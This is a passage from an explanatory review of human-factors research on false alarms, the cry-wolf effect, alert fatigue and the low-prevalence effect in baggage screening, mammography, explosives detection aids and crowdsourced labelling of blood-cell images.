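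All this assumes that she chooses blindly. If she could tell perfectly which alerts were true, she would also answer exactly 90, for the same response rate of 15%, but she would catch every event the machine flagged. A response rate that matches the share of true alarms can therefore come from guesswork or from excellent judgement, and the only way to distinguish them is to count the true alarms she ignored.

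Manzey and colleagues had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant. The students ordered supplies while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. They could not inspect the containers themselves. The alarm caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied how many containers were faulty, so that the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% for one group to 90% for another.

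When 10% of alarms were true, students came to answer an average of 16% of them, close to matching the share that were true, but few individuals answered at that rate. Across the groups in which at most half the alarms were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored at least nine alarms in ten, three answered nearly all of them, and 16 answered some and ignored others. The students who answered only some tended to answer a larger percentage of alarms than were true. Manzey and colleagues suspect that these students were reluctant to ignore alarms altogether, even though ignoring them all would have earned more whenever most alarms were false.

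### Being able to check

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let a new group of 80 students open an image of the container before deciding. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine out of ten alarms were false, the students checked nearly all of them, and 98% of their decisions on alarms were correct.

Checking alarms made the students more accurate but left less time for their other task. In the groups where at most half the alarms were true, they completed about 61 supply orders per block, compared with 75 in the first experiment. A check took about eight seconds, and at the pace of the first experiment a student could earn a little over one point from orders in that time. A right decision on a container earned two points and a wrong one lost two. By a rough estimate, if one alarm in ten was true, checking an alarm instead of ignoring it gained 0.4 points on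 average, less than half of what the student could have earned from orders in the same time. If three in ten were true, checking gained 1.2 points, about as much as the orders would have earned.

The students who mostly heard false alarms were thus checking too much under the experiment's scoring. When nine alarms in ten were true, a check was again worth 0.4 points, but students often skipped it and acted on the alarm. They accepted a 10% risk of a needless repair but not a 10% risk of letting a faulty container through, although both mistakes carried the same penalty. People may come to an experiment already believing that a miss is worse, as it is in most real monitoring jobs.

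Students also responded sharply to missed events. They hardly ever checked a silent container when 98% of silences were safe, but they checked about 40% of them when 93% were safe, even though the alarms in that second group were true more often. Missed events reduced their reliance on silence and false alarms did not appear to, which supports Meyer's prediction over Dixon's result. The two experiments are hard to compare, though, because students in the chemical plant had to click to see the raw data, while Dixon's students could glance at the gauge at any time, and it takes much less to prompt a glance than a click.

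In a third experiment, making the check take nearly twice as long had little effect. In a fourth, however, Manzey and colleagues gave students a third task to do at the same time. Students whose alarms were 90% false went back to ignoring most of them, and three of the twelve ignored more than nine in ten. When 70% of alarms were false, checking was still the most common response. Access to the raw data therefore protects against the cry-wolf effect as long as people have time to use it.

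### Conflict alerts in American air traffic control

Air traffic controllers can see the raw data throughout their shifts. Their radar system gives a conflict alert when it predicts a loss of separation, meaning that two aircraft will come closer together than the rules allow. These alerts are often false, and *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009) notes that the cry-wolf effect has been partly blamed for some collisions.

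That article and a shorter symposium paper, Wickens, Rice and colleagues' *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), report a field study of 497 conflict alerts at five air traffic control facilities. The researchers used radar tracks from around the time of each alert to determine whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long the change took and whether the aircraft lost separation.

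Overall, 47% of the alerts were false, and the rate differed between facilities. Controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts did not leave more true alerts unanswered or react to them later, and their aircraft did not lose separation more often. This suggests that false alerts had not led controllers to disregard the system.

The radar tracks suggest that this was because controllers had often seen the conflict developing and acted before the alert sounded. Watching the radar is their main job, so unlike the students in the chemical plant, they didn't have to stop another task to check an alert. When an alert sounded, they could usually judge it from what they already knew.

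This also limits what the study can show about compliance. A controller who turns an aircraft ten seconds before the alert is not complying with it and would have turned the aircraft without the system. The findings are good evidence that false alerts were not making these facilities less safe, but weaker evidence that controllers would respond to a true alert about a conflict they had overlooked, which is the situation the system is meant for.

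Another explanation is that many false alerts make sense to the controller. Suppose she has told a climbing aircraft to level off safely below another one. Software that projects only the current climb, without accounting for her instruction, will predict a conflict and sound an alert. She can see why it sounded, so it gives her no reason to think the system is broken. An alert with no visible cause would damage her trust more. This explanation is plausible, but it has less support than the explanation that controllers acted early, because radar tracks don't record what they thought of an alert.

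Also, just over half of the alerts were true. Getty's participants still responded quickly when only 39% were, so a laboratory experiment with the same share of true alarms as these facilities might not have found much of a cry-wolf effect either. Five facilities is also a small sample. Crowded airspace could both cause more false alerts and make controllers more watchful, which would hide any harm from the false alerts.

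Other air traffic systems give far more false alerts. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in American en-route centres were nuisance alerts, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. These estimates were based on how long alerts lasted and on whether and when controllers responded, so they can't show whether controllers were right not to respond. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that subject experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts as false over eleven months in an upper-airspace system in West Africa. A controller who ignored every alert would have been right about more than 99% of them, but two true alerts are too few to measure how often controllers miss real conflicts.

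### Alert fatigue

Hospital staff and computer-security analysts often use the term "alert fatigue" when people become less responsive to alerts because they receive so many. The term covers at least two problems. In the cry-wolf effect, people doubt each alert because so many have been false. A shortage of time can also cause misses, even among people who take every alert seriously.

Suppose each of the 585 alerts takes two minutes to investigate, or 19.5 hours in total. A reviewer can investigate 240 in an eight-hour shift, and if she takes them in no particular order, she will find about 37 of the 90 true alerts. She will miss the other 53 because she runs out of time, even if she trusts the system as much as before. A second reviewer would therefore help, but telling her to be more vigilant would not.

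Organisations often count how many alerts their staff dismiss, but that count alone is weak evidence of fatigue. If doctors override 90% of a hospital's drug warnings and 90% of the warnings are irrelevant, they may be making no mistakes. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, but many of those alerts were very brief. A sound test must establish independently which alerts were true, then compare how often people missed the true ones under light and heavy loads. It should also record whether they opened each alert, because dismissing an opened alert is a different kind of mistake from never opening it, which may result from a lack of time.

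### Graded alarms

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, so it gives the same signal whether an event is nearly certain or only possible. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, proposed alarms that also show how likely the event is, such as amber for "possible" and red for "probable". The designer keeps the usual alert threshold and adds a stricter one to separate strong alerts from weak ones.

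In the example of 10,000 cases, a stricter threshold that only 0.5% of event-free cases reach would, on the standard signal detection model, still catch about 64% of events. The 585 alerts then split into two grades:

| Grade | Alerts | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 113 | 64 | 56% |
| Amber | 472 | 26 | 5.6% |

A reviewer who investigates the red alerts first will finish them in under four hours and can spend the rest of her shift on amber ones. She finds about 71 of the 90 true alerts, up from 37, even though the machine's d′ has not improved and it flags the same cases as before.

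In the experiment by Sorkin and colleagues, participants did a tracking task while also judging whether a display of four numbers came from a "signal". The graded alarm helped them divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to the demands on their attention. The experiment was more a demonstration than a test, because it had only four participants and the benefit appeared only under a heavy workload.

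Later studies with more people have mostly found that graded alarms lead to better decisions than two-state alarms. Manzey and colleagues report that the improvement is significant where people have no other information, and they recommend graded alarms there. A person who can easily check an alert gets a better answer by checking it than by relying on its grade, although the grade can still save time by showing which alerts to check.

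Wickens and Colcombe found no advantage in three levels of alert over two. However, their levels reflected how close another aircraft would come, which measures urgency or severity as much as likelihood. A single scale can't show both how urgent or severe a conflict is and how likely it is, because a pilot can be certain that an aircraft will pass at a moderate distance or unsure whether one will pass dangerously close.

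A graded alarm also creates a category of alerts that people will learn to ignore. Only about one amber alert in eighteen is true, so the cry-wolf effect is likely to mainly affect responses to amber alerts. A reviewer who ignores all of them will miss 26 events that the machine flagged. If she cannot check the alerts, ignoring them all is the right choice only when a miss is less than about 17 times as bad as a needless response.

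## Baggage X-ray search: why rare targets are missed and what feedback does

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they work without automated alerts. Radiologists first suggested this, but many of the experiments that established it came from concern about airport baggage screening, where almost every bag is harmless.

In 2005, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search artificial images of baggage for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022).

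In 1,000 images, those rates mean that 35 of 500 targets are missed at the highest prevalence and 3 of 10 at the lowest. Misses fall as targets become rarer, so an employer who counted only misses would think performance had improved, even though each target is about four times as likely to be missed.

Older research showed that people watching for rare signals miss many of them, but those signals were brief, so an observer could miss one by looking away. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that an X-ray image stays on the screen until the searcher moves on. A person who misses a knife in a bag therefore either stopped looking too soon or looked at the knife and didn't report it.

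### Slips of the hand

The simplest explanation for these misses is that the searcher sees the target but presses the wrong key. Someone who answers "nothing there" 99 times in 100 gets into a rhythm and may press that key again before she can stop herself. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff proposed this in 2007. If they were right, people who could change their last answer would recover most of the missed targets.

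Kunar reports that in several later studies that removed such slips, people still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts slips as the explanation in some circumstances, and they are probably most common with simple displays that people answer quickly. An "undo" button is a simple precaution, but it can't help searchers who don't know they have missed a target.

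### Two decisions in every search

In 2010, Wolfe and Michael Van Wert proposed a fuller explanation, the multiple-decision model. In this model, a searcher picks out an object in the bag and decides whether it looks enough like a threat to report. If it does, she reports it and the search ends. If it doesn't, she decides whether she has searched long enough. She then either answers "nothing there" or moves on to another object and repeats both decisions.

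When targets are rare, the searcher gives up sooner and needs more evidence before she reports an object. She can therefore miss a knife either because she never looked at it or because she looked and dismissed it. Suppose that when knives are common, she looks at 95% of them and recognises 98% of those, so she finds 93% overall. If rarity lowers these figures to 85% and 82%, she finds only 70%. Together, these two moderate changes produce a fall as large as the one in Wolfe's experiment.

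Eye-movement studies provide direct evidence of earlier quitting. Anina Rich and colleagues found that people made fewer eye movements when targets were rare, and more often failed to look at the target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes the same pattern in later work, in which searchers looked at fewer objects per image as prevalence fell. Slips of the hand can't explain these misses, because a person who never looked at the target had nothing to report.

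The evidence for a stricter criterion is that false alarms usually fall along with hits. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each comparing low prevalence (1% to 30%) with medium prevalence (around 50%). On average, the criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter at low prevalence, a very large effect. They found no reliable change in d′, the measure of how well people tell targets from harmless objects.

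This matters for choosing between the two parts of the model, because earlier quitting on its own should lower d′. Suppose a searcher who inspects every object in a bag of 20 catches 90% of targets and gives false alarms on 5% of harmless bags. If she stops after 14 objects but judges each one as before, she catches 63% of targets and gives false alarms on about 3.5% of harmless bags. Her d′ falls from 2.9 to 2.1, and her measured criterion rises from 0.18 to 0.74, although she hasn't become more demanding about what counts as a threat. If searchers in these studies had missed many of the targets by quitting early, the average d′ should have fallen noticeably, and it didn't.

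A stricter criterion is therefore probably the larger cause, but the estimate is uncertain. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Shifts in criterion tended to be larger in smaller studies, which suggests that some small studies with weaker results went unpublished. d′ is also hard to measure when searchers give almost no false alarms. The balance may also differ between tasks, since d′ changed in some individual studies.

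### What feedback teaches a searcher

At a prevalence of 1%, a searcher who always answers "nothing there" is right 99% of the time. If someone tells her after each bag whether she was right, she learns nearly every time that the bag was harmless. Caruso and colleagues think this strengthens her expectation that bags are harmless, so she needs more evidence before she reports a target.

Learning of her errors also pushes a screener to require stronger evidence before she reports a target. Suppose she misses 30% of targets and gives false alarms on 2% of harmless bags. Over 1,000 bags with ten targets, she learns of three misses and about 20 false alarms. If she adjusts her criterion slightly after each error, she will make it stricter far more often than she relaxes it. If half the bags contained targets and she missed 7% of them, with the same false alarm rate, she would learn of 35 misses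 and ten false alarms, and most of her adjustments would relax the criterion.

The combined data fit this account. In studies that gave feedback after every trial, the shift in criterion was about one standard deviation larger than in studies without feedback, though the margin of error runs from almost zero to nearly two standard deviations. Feedback given only at the end of a block of trials made no reliable difference, but all six comparisons of this kind came from a single publication.

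In some other tasks, the low-prevalence effect appears only when people learn whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments that found this for spotting road hazards and matching unfamiliar faces, and people who label blood cells respond to feedback in a similar way. When people sort objects into categories without feedback, they may even do the opposite and start to count doubtful cases as members of the category that has become rare. Someone who rarely says "yes" and gets no feedback may begin to suspect that she is missing something.

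Nobody marks airport screeners' answers, but feedback may still affect them because they do get some, and it is one-sided. If a screener sends a harmless bag to be searched by hand, a colleague opens it and finds nothing. If she lets a knife through, she'll probably never hear about it. Even a screener who makes both errors equally often will learn mainly of her false alarms. Laboratory feedback after every trial isn't a good model of this, and Caruso and colleagues warn that it may overstate the effect in workplaces where people seldom learn how they did.

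Feedback can make searchers more or less strict about reporting a target. Jeremy Schwark and colleagues falsely told searchers that they had missed targets in some harmless images. The searchers relaxed their criterion and found more of the real targets. An airport could hardly give its screeners false feedback for long, but it can change the mix of bags on which they get accurate feedback.

### Short bursts of common targets

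In a study published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists some of them: having people search in pairs, having the computer force them to answer more slowly, adding a second kind of target that appeared often, and putting several targets in one image. None of these improved the detection of rare targets.

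One method that reduced misses was to interrupt long runs of low-prevalence search, in which people got no feedback, with short bursts in which targets were common and every answer got feedback. When targets became rare again, people kept using a more relaxed criterion for reporting them. They caught more of the rare targets but also gave more false alarms, as one would expect if the bursts had changed their criterion without improving their ability to tell targets from other items.

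Forcing people to slow down didn't help, which is evidence that quitting too soon was not the main reason they missed rare targets. It isn't decisive, because Rich's work suggests that delays can reduce the shift in some conditions. The burst worked because it changed what people expected. During the burst, most of the errors they were told about were misses, and afterwards nobody corrected their impression that targets were fairly common.

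A burst therefore leaves people with a false but potentially useful belief about prevalence. If a searcher believes that 10% of bags contain a threat when the true figure is 1%, she puts the odds against a threat at 9 to 1 instead of 99 to 1, and needs only about an eleventh as much evidence as before. A searcher with accurate beliefs would behave the same way if she came to see a miss as 11 times as bad as she had thought. Managers who believe their screeners undervalue misses can correct for this by making threats seem more common.

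The number of extra false alarms for each extra threat found depends on how rare threats actually are. When the reader in the first section relaxed her criterion, her hit rate rose from 44% to 70% and her false alarm rate rose from 1% to 5%. If one bag in a hundred contains a threat, that change produces about 15 extra false alarms for each extra threat she finds. If one bag in a million does, it produces about 150,000. That many false alarms may still be justified to stop a bomb, but surely not to stop a pair of scissors.

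Wolfe and other colleagues later tested airport screeners, and Caruso and colleagues list that study among those in which bursts relaxed the criterion. They also cite it as evidence that professional searchers show the low-prevalence effect much like novices. In their own analysis, expertise made no significant difference to the criterion shift. Training can teach screeners what a detonator looks like, but it doesn't seem to stop them from needing more evidence to report one when detonators are rare.

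### Fictional threats in real bags

Airports already raise the number of threats that screeners see by using threat image projection, software that inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of real passengers' bags. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, reports that the resulting prevalence of prohibited articles is about 2–4%. Inspectors also send test items through checkpoints. Together, the projected images and these covert tests put a simulated explosive in one or two of every hundred images.

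The software records which images it has altered, so it can alert a screener immediately when she misses a fictional threat. Screeners almost never get this feedback from real threats. Managers can also use the results to compare screeners, which they could not do with real bombs.

A prevalence of 2–4% is still low, however. Wolfe's volunteers missed more than twice the share of targets at a prevalence of 10% as at 50%, and most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined set their low prevalence between 2% and 5%. Projection at 2–4% raises the prevalence screeners face from near zero to a level at which experimenters routinely find a large effect of low prevalence.

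The 2007 result suggests a different schedule. Instead of spreading 30 fictional threats evenly over 1,000 bags, for a prevalence of 3%, an airport could put all 30 into one run of 60 bags with full feedback, for a prevalence of 50%, and none in the other 940. This burst might leave the screener with a more relaxed criterion, but she might also notice that fictional threats always come together and stop expecting any between bursts.

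*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested inserted targets in a search of breast images and found that they did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. An airport choosing between inserting more fictional threats and adding a second screener can't assume that the fictional threats will help more.

### Cancers in a hospital's daily work

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. This figure doesn't show that rarity caused the misses, because nobody knows how many of the same threats those screeners would have caught had threats been common. Testing the effect of rarity requires comparing miss rates for the same targets at two prevalences.

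Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) ran such a test in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with a known cancer and 50 without one to the routine work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. The added cases had fictitious names, and no radiologist reported noticing them. They raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours, knowing that it was an experiment.

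The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work, but only 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of the fifteen cancers that had gone unreported in the clinic, so those seven must have been visible. The radiologists also gave fewer false positives in the clinic (20% against 27%), though a difference of that size could be chance.

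The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, a radiologist knew that no patient's treatment depended on her answer and that reporting a doubtful shadow would not lead to a biopsy. That alone might have made her readier to say "cancer". Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should have been higher with patients who seemed real. This is a good answer to the concern that radiologists tried less hard in the clinic, but it doesn't rule out that they were more reluctant there to cause needless tests.

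A change of criterion alone also doesn't seem to explain the rates. They give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so the radiologists may have been worse at telling cancers from harmless tissue in the clinic, in addition to demanding more evidence there. Shorter looks would produce that pattern, as in the example of the searcher who stops after 14 objects. The difference in d′ is weak evidence at most, because it is based on only 50 cancers, each read once in the clinic.

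Separating these causes completely would have been nearly impossible. Raising the prevalence in the clinic to 50% would have alerted the radiologists at once, and a laboratory session at 1% would have required thousands of normal mammograms. The study is still strong evidence that experts miss many visible cancers in ordinary work, and fairly strong evidence that rarity is one of the reasons.

In 2018, Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock extended the finding to office work in an experiment where people had to spot rare malicious emails among ordinary ones. Judging an email doesn't require searching for a small object, so their result suggests that people also judge whole items more leniently when bad ones are rare. Companies that send their staff fake phishing messages are doing much the same thing as airports that project fictional bombs into X-ray images.

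### Automated bomb detection

An alert system changes the prevalence that a searcher faces. In the example of 10,000 cases, 1% of all cases contained an event, compared with 15% of flagged cases and 0.11% of unflagged ones. The low-prevalence effect should therefore be strongest on unflagged cases. A screener might miss bombs in unflagged bags even if she doesn't trust the machine at all, because she hardly ever finds one there.

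Explosives detection systems for cabin baggage draw red frames around areas of an X-ray image that might contain explosives. In most countries, a flagged bag goes straight to a manual search, but in some, the screener looks at the framed area and decides whether the bag needs one. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested the procedure in which the screener decides, with 122 screeners. CASRA's newsletter describes the results.

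The screeners worked with one of three simulated aids:

| Aid | Explosives flagged | Harmless bags flagged | Share of alarms that were true | Alarms the screeners accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like current machines | 86% | 20% | about 30% | 28% |
| Few false alarms | 60% | 5% | about 50% | 48% |
| Current machine, on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | about 30% | 32% |

The share of alarms that the screeners accepted was close to the share that were true, as in the study by Bliss and colleagues. They accepted true alarms more often than false ones, so their choices were not random. But with the first automated aid, they rejected about half of the true alarms on bare explosives. These are blocks of material without wires or a detonator, and they often look like harmless organic material. For these targets, the screeners and the machine together did worse than the machine would have done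 alone.

Complete bombs, with wires and a detonator, were much easier to recognise. The screeners found between 79% and 88% of them with every aid, including the one that flagged only 21%. Even if they caught every bomb this aid flagged, they must have found at least 73% of those it missed. So the lack of an alert can't have reduced detection much when trained screeners could recognise the target themselves.

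Alarms were also correct more often in the experiment than they would be at a checkpoint. Since 30% of the first aid's alarms were true, about 9% of the images must have contained explosives. At a checkpoint, only 1–2% of images do, even counting fictional threats, so only about 4–8% of the same aid's alarms would be true. If screeners there also accept alarms about as often as they prove true, they will reject most of them.

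Huegli (also spelled Hügli), Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, made the bombs harder to see by hiding them in laptops and other electronic devices. One group of screeners saw the devices in separate trays and another saw them inside packed bags. Both groups had an aid that flagged 12 of the 16 bombs and 9% of the other images. A third group saw the trays without the aid.

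When the devices were in trays, screeners with the aid found more bombs than those without it, but they also raised nearly twice as many false alarms. They rejected 42% of the aid's true alarms and missed 60% of the bombs it didn't flag. When the devices were inside bags, screeners with the aid rejected 54% of the true alarms and missed 82% of the unflagged bombs. By the formula from the first section, screeners with the aid found about 54% of all the bombs in trays and about 39% of those in bags, while the machine alone flagged 75%.

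Huegli and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that the screeners missed most unflagged bombs because they relied too much on the aid. The paper analyses unflagged bombs only for the screeners who had the aid, and no group searched packed bags without it. Each condition also had only four unflagged bombs. Many screeners failed to recognise a bomb even with a red frame around it, so they might well have missed most of the unframed ones without the aid. By Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, a miss counts as automation bias only if the evidence was accessible to the screener, and the evidence of a bomb inside a laptop in a full bag may not have been.

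The average rates suggest another reading:

| Where the devices were | Images | Bombs reported | Harmless images reported | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In trays | Flagged | 58% | 13% | 1.3 | 0.46 |
| In trays | Unflagged | 40% | 9% | 1.1 | 0.80 |
| In bags | Flagged | 46% | 8% | 1.3 | 0.75 |
| In bags | Unflagged | 18% | 3% | 1.0 | 1.40 |

These values of d′ and the criterion are rough because they come from group averages and some of the false alarms were probably for guns or knives. But the screeners' d′ was only a little lower on unflagged images than on flagged ones, while their criterion was much stricter. About 26% of the flagged images contained a bomb, compared with only 1.2% of the unflagged ones, so a stricter criterion on unflagged images would be expected from the low-prevalence effect. Up to a point, a well-informed screener should also be stricter on those images.

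Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every flagged bag to a manual search instead of letting the screener decide. If that search found every bomb, and screeners went on treating unflagged bags as before, detection would rise from about 54% to 85% for devices in trays and from 39% to about 80% for devices in bags. But staff would also have to search every harmless bag that the aid flags, and screeners now clear about nine in ten of those on the screen. CASRA considers this workable if the aid flags about 5% of bags, but not if it flags 20%. Newer computed tomography scanners may bring the rate below 5%.

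Flags can also affect the search for items the machine isn't designed to detect. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analysed the results of 99 screeners who searched for bombs, guns and knives with an aid designed to flag only bombs. All the screeners got the same number of wrong alarms, but one group got them on harmless bags, another on bags with a gun or knife outside the aid's red frame, and a third on a mixture of both.

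This time the bombs were not hidden in electronics, and the screeners found 90–93% of them. The aid flagged 75%, so the screeners must have found at least 60% of the bombs it missed. But screeners whose wrong alarms fell on bags with a weapon elsewhere missed roughly eight percentage points more of the knives than those whose wrong alarms fell on harmless bags. In the multiple-decision model's terms, they may have checked the framed area, decided it was harmless and stopped searching too soon.

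Nearly a quarter of the images in this experiment contained a threat. Threats are far rarer at a real checkpoint, so Huegli and colleagues expect the harm to be greater there. Sending every flagged bag to a manual search would help with knives as well, if the searcher opens the bag instead of only swabbing it for traces of explosive.

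## Labelling blood cells: changing the share of positives in feedback

The baggage searchers who caught more rare targets after a short period when targets were common had received feedback during that period. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested whether feedback could also help people who label medical images catch rare positives. The labellers had no automated alerts, so neither alerts nor their absence can explain what they missed. This makes the effect of feedback alone easier to see.

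Labellers look at an image of a white blood cell and decide whether the cell is a blast, an abnormal cell that is often a sign of leukaemia. Companies collect these labels in bulk to train image-recognition software. They often send each image to several people and take the majority's answer, expecting individual mistakes to cancel out.

### When a majority vote adds misses

To test that expectation, Epping and colleagues reanalysed data that Jennifer Trueblood and others had collected for *Disentangling prevalence induced biases in medical image decision-making* (2021). In one experiment, 57 students classified cells in blocks of 80. After two blocks in which half the cells were blasts, one group saw blocks with 10% blasts and the other saw blocks with 90%. The researchers told the students the proportion before each block and gave no feedback after the practice blocks. Another 39 students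 classified cells in blocks with 25%, 50% and 75% blasts.

At 10% prevalence, the students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average. Epping and colleagues simulated majority votes by drawing seven students' answers to each image at random. In most conditions, the majority made fewer errors of both kinds than the average student. But at 10% prevalence, the majority missed more blasts than the average student, and the miss rate rose as the number of votes went from one to seven. At 90% prevalence, the false-alarm rate rose in the same way.

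A vote among three people shows why. Suppose each person recognises a blast with probability *p*, independently of the others. All three are right with probability *p*³. Exactly two are right with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), because any one of the three can be the person who is wrong. Therefore:

P(majority is right) = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

Subtracting *p* gives the gain from voting, *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), which is positive when *p* is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. The majority recognises 78.4% of blasts (0.343 + 0.441) if each person recognises 70%, but only 35.2% (0.064 + 0.288) if each person recognises 40%.

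A miss rate of 51.1% is just above 50%, the point past which a majority vote increases misses. On the same assumptions, seven votes would raise the rate to about 52%, so voting does little harm. But the company would pay for six more opinions on every cell and still miss about half the blasts.

The formula also treats all blasts as equally hard to recognise. When some are harder than others, a majority vote can catch fewer blasts than the average person does, so a company can't assume that voting is safe just because its average labeller catches more than half of them. Suppose that 40% of people recognise each of 60 hard blasts, and 95% recognise each of 40 easy ones. The average person catches 62 of the 100, a majority of three catches about 61, and the majority of a very large crowd catches only the 40 easy ones.

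Rarity can lower *p* in two ways. Trueblood (2022), in *Behavioral Science Contributions to Medical Image Decision-making*, describes both with a model in which a person gathers evidence until she has enough for one answer or the other. If she expects few blasts, she may start closer to the answer "normal" and need less evidence to give it. Or she may read the cell differently, so that the same image seems less like a blast. Both appear as a stricter criterion in signal detection theory. In the model, a longer look reduces the effect of a biased start but does not correct a biased reading of the image.

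The students mainly showed a biased start, while 19 laboratory professionals mainly showed a biased reading. This might suggest that more time would not help experts much. But the professionals worked only at 50% and 90% prevalence, so their results are not direct evidence of how experts judge blasts when blasts are rare.

### Changing the feedback and leaving the work alone

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app whose users label medical images in contests for small cash prizes. A third of the images in each contest were test images with known answers. The app showed players the correct answer after each of these, and only these counted towards winning. The other two thirds, mixed in at random, were the images that needed labels, and players got no feedback on them.

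The researchers randomly assigned the app's users to one of four versions. In all four, blasts made up 20% of the images that needed labels. Blasts also made up 20% of the test images for about half the players, but 50% for the rest. Within each group, some players answered yes or no and others used a slider to state the probability of a blast.

When 20% of the test images were blasts, players missed around 35–40% of the blasts among the images that needed labels and gave false alarms on around 10–15% of the normal cells. When 50% were blasts, players missed a smaller share of the blasts and gave false alarms on a larger share of the normal cells, so the two error rates were much closer together. This happened with both kinds of answer.

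Part of this difference was a sensible response to the prizes. A player who answered yes or no won by being right about the test images as often as possible. If 20% of those images showed blasts, she should have answered "yes" only when the evidence favoured a blast by more than 4 to 1, whereas if 50% did, any evidence in favour was enough. Since she didn't know which images counted, she had to apply the same standard to all of them. Players with 20% feedback may have missed blasts because they were playing the contest well, even though the company would have preferred fewer misses.

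The balanced contests also contained more blasts overall (30% of all images, against 20%), which might have affected players even without feedback. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, provide evidence against this. They tested 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, mostly laboratory technologists, on blood cell images from the same hospital, without telling them how common blasts were. With feedback after every image, both groups became stricter when the share of blasts fell from 50% to 20%, though the professionals changed less. Their d′ stayed about the same. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed significantly.

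Some of these people did the block with feedback first, ending at 20% blasts. They then started a block without feedback, in which half of the first 120 cells were blasts, but their criterion stayed strict throughout those cells. Since more blasts alone did not relax it, the feedback probably caused most of the change on DiagnosUs.

Feedback can also affect decisions after it stops. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, used the same app for contests with images of skin lesions, of which 20% or 50% were melanomas. Players were more willing to report melanoma in their next contest after one with feedback and 50% melanomas, and less willing after one with feedback and 20%. These shifts were modest, but they were as large in the second half of the next contest as in the first, and the delay between contests made no significant difference. A company might therefore get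 some of the benefit from a balanced training session before the real work begins.

### Yes-or-no answers and stated probabilities

Individual players missed about as many blasts when they stated probabilities as when they answered yes or no, if a probability below 50% counts as "no". The answer format mattered more when Epping and colleagues combined nine people's answers to each image. With 20% blasts in the feedback, the majority vote on yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the blasts, while the average of the stated probabilities missed far fewer.

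Suppose four of nine people put the chance that a cell is a blast at 80%, and the other five put it at 40%. The vote is five to four against a blast, but the average probability is 58%, so averaging labels the cell a blast. A vote counts a doubtful "no" the same as a confident one. People who expect few blasts presumably give a doubtful "no" for many real blasts, and averaging can label some of those cells correctly.

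Where blasts are common, stated probabilities may have no such advantage. In *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) ran contests in which half the images were blasts. When they combined all the answers to each image, majority votes and average probabilities were both right about 88% of the time.

### Correcting individuals and correcting the crowd

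Stated probabilities can be wrong in systematic ways. Some people are too sure of themselves, and some lean towards one answer. The linear-in-log-odds correction adjusts for both:

ln[*f* / (1 − *f*)] = α × ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] + β

Here *p* is the stated probability and *f* is the corrected one. An α between 0 and 1 makes an overconfident person's answers less extreme, and an α above 1 makes an underconfident person's answers more extreme. A positive β raises the answers of someone who tends to underestimate the chance of a blast. Researchers find α and β by comparing people's answers for a set of images with the images' known classes. Han and Budescu note in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) that the method is widely used to correct probability forecasts.

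If the stated probability is 20%, with α = 0.5 and β = 1, the log-odds are ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39. Halving that and adding 1 gives 0.31, or odds of about 1.36 to 1. This is a probability of 57.6%, so the cell's label changes from "normal" to "blast".

Epping and colleagues first fitted the correction separately to each player. Among players with 20% blasts in their feedback, it raised the individual miss rate to about 58% and cut the false-alarm rate to about 3%. They warn that individual corrections can go too far when positives are rare and can be unstable when each person has seen few test images.

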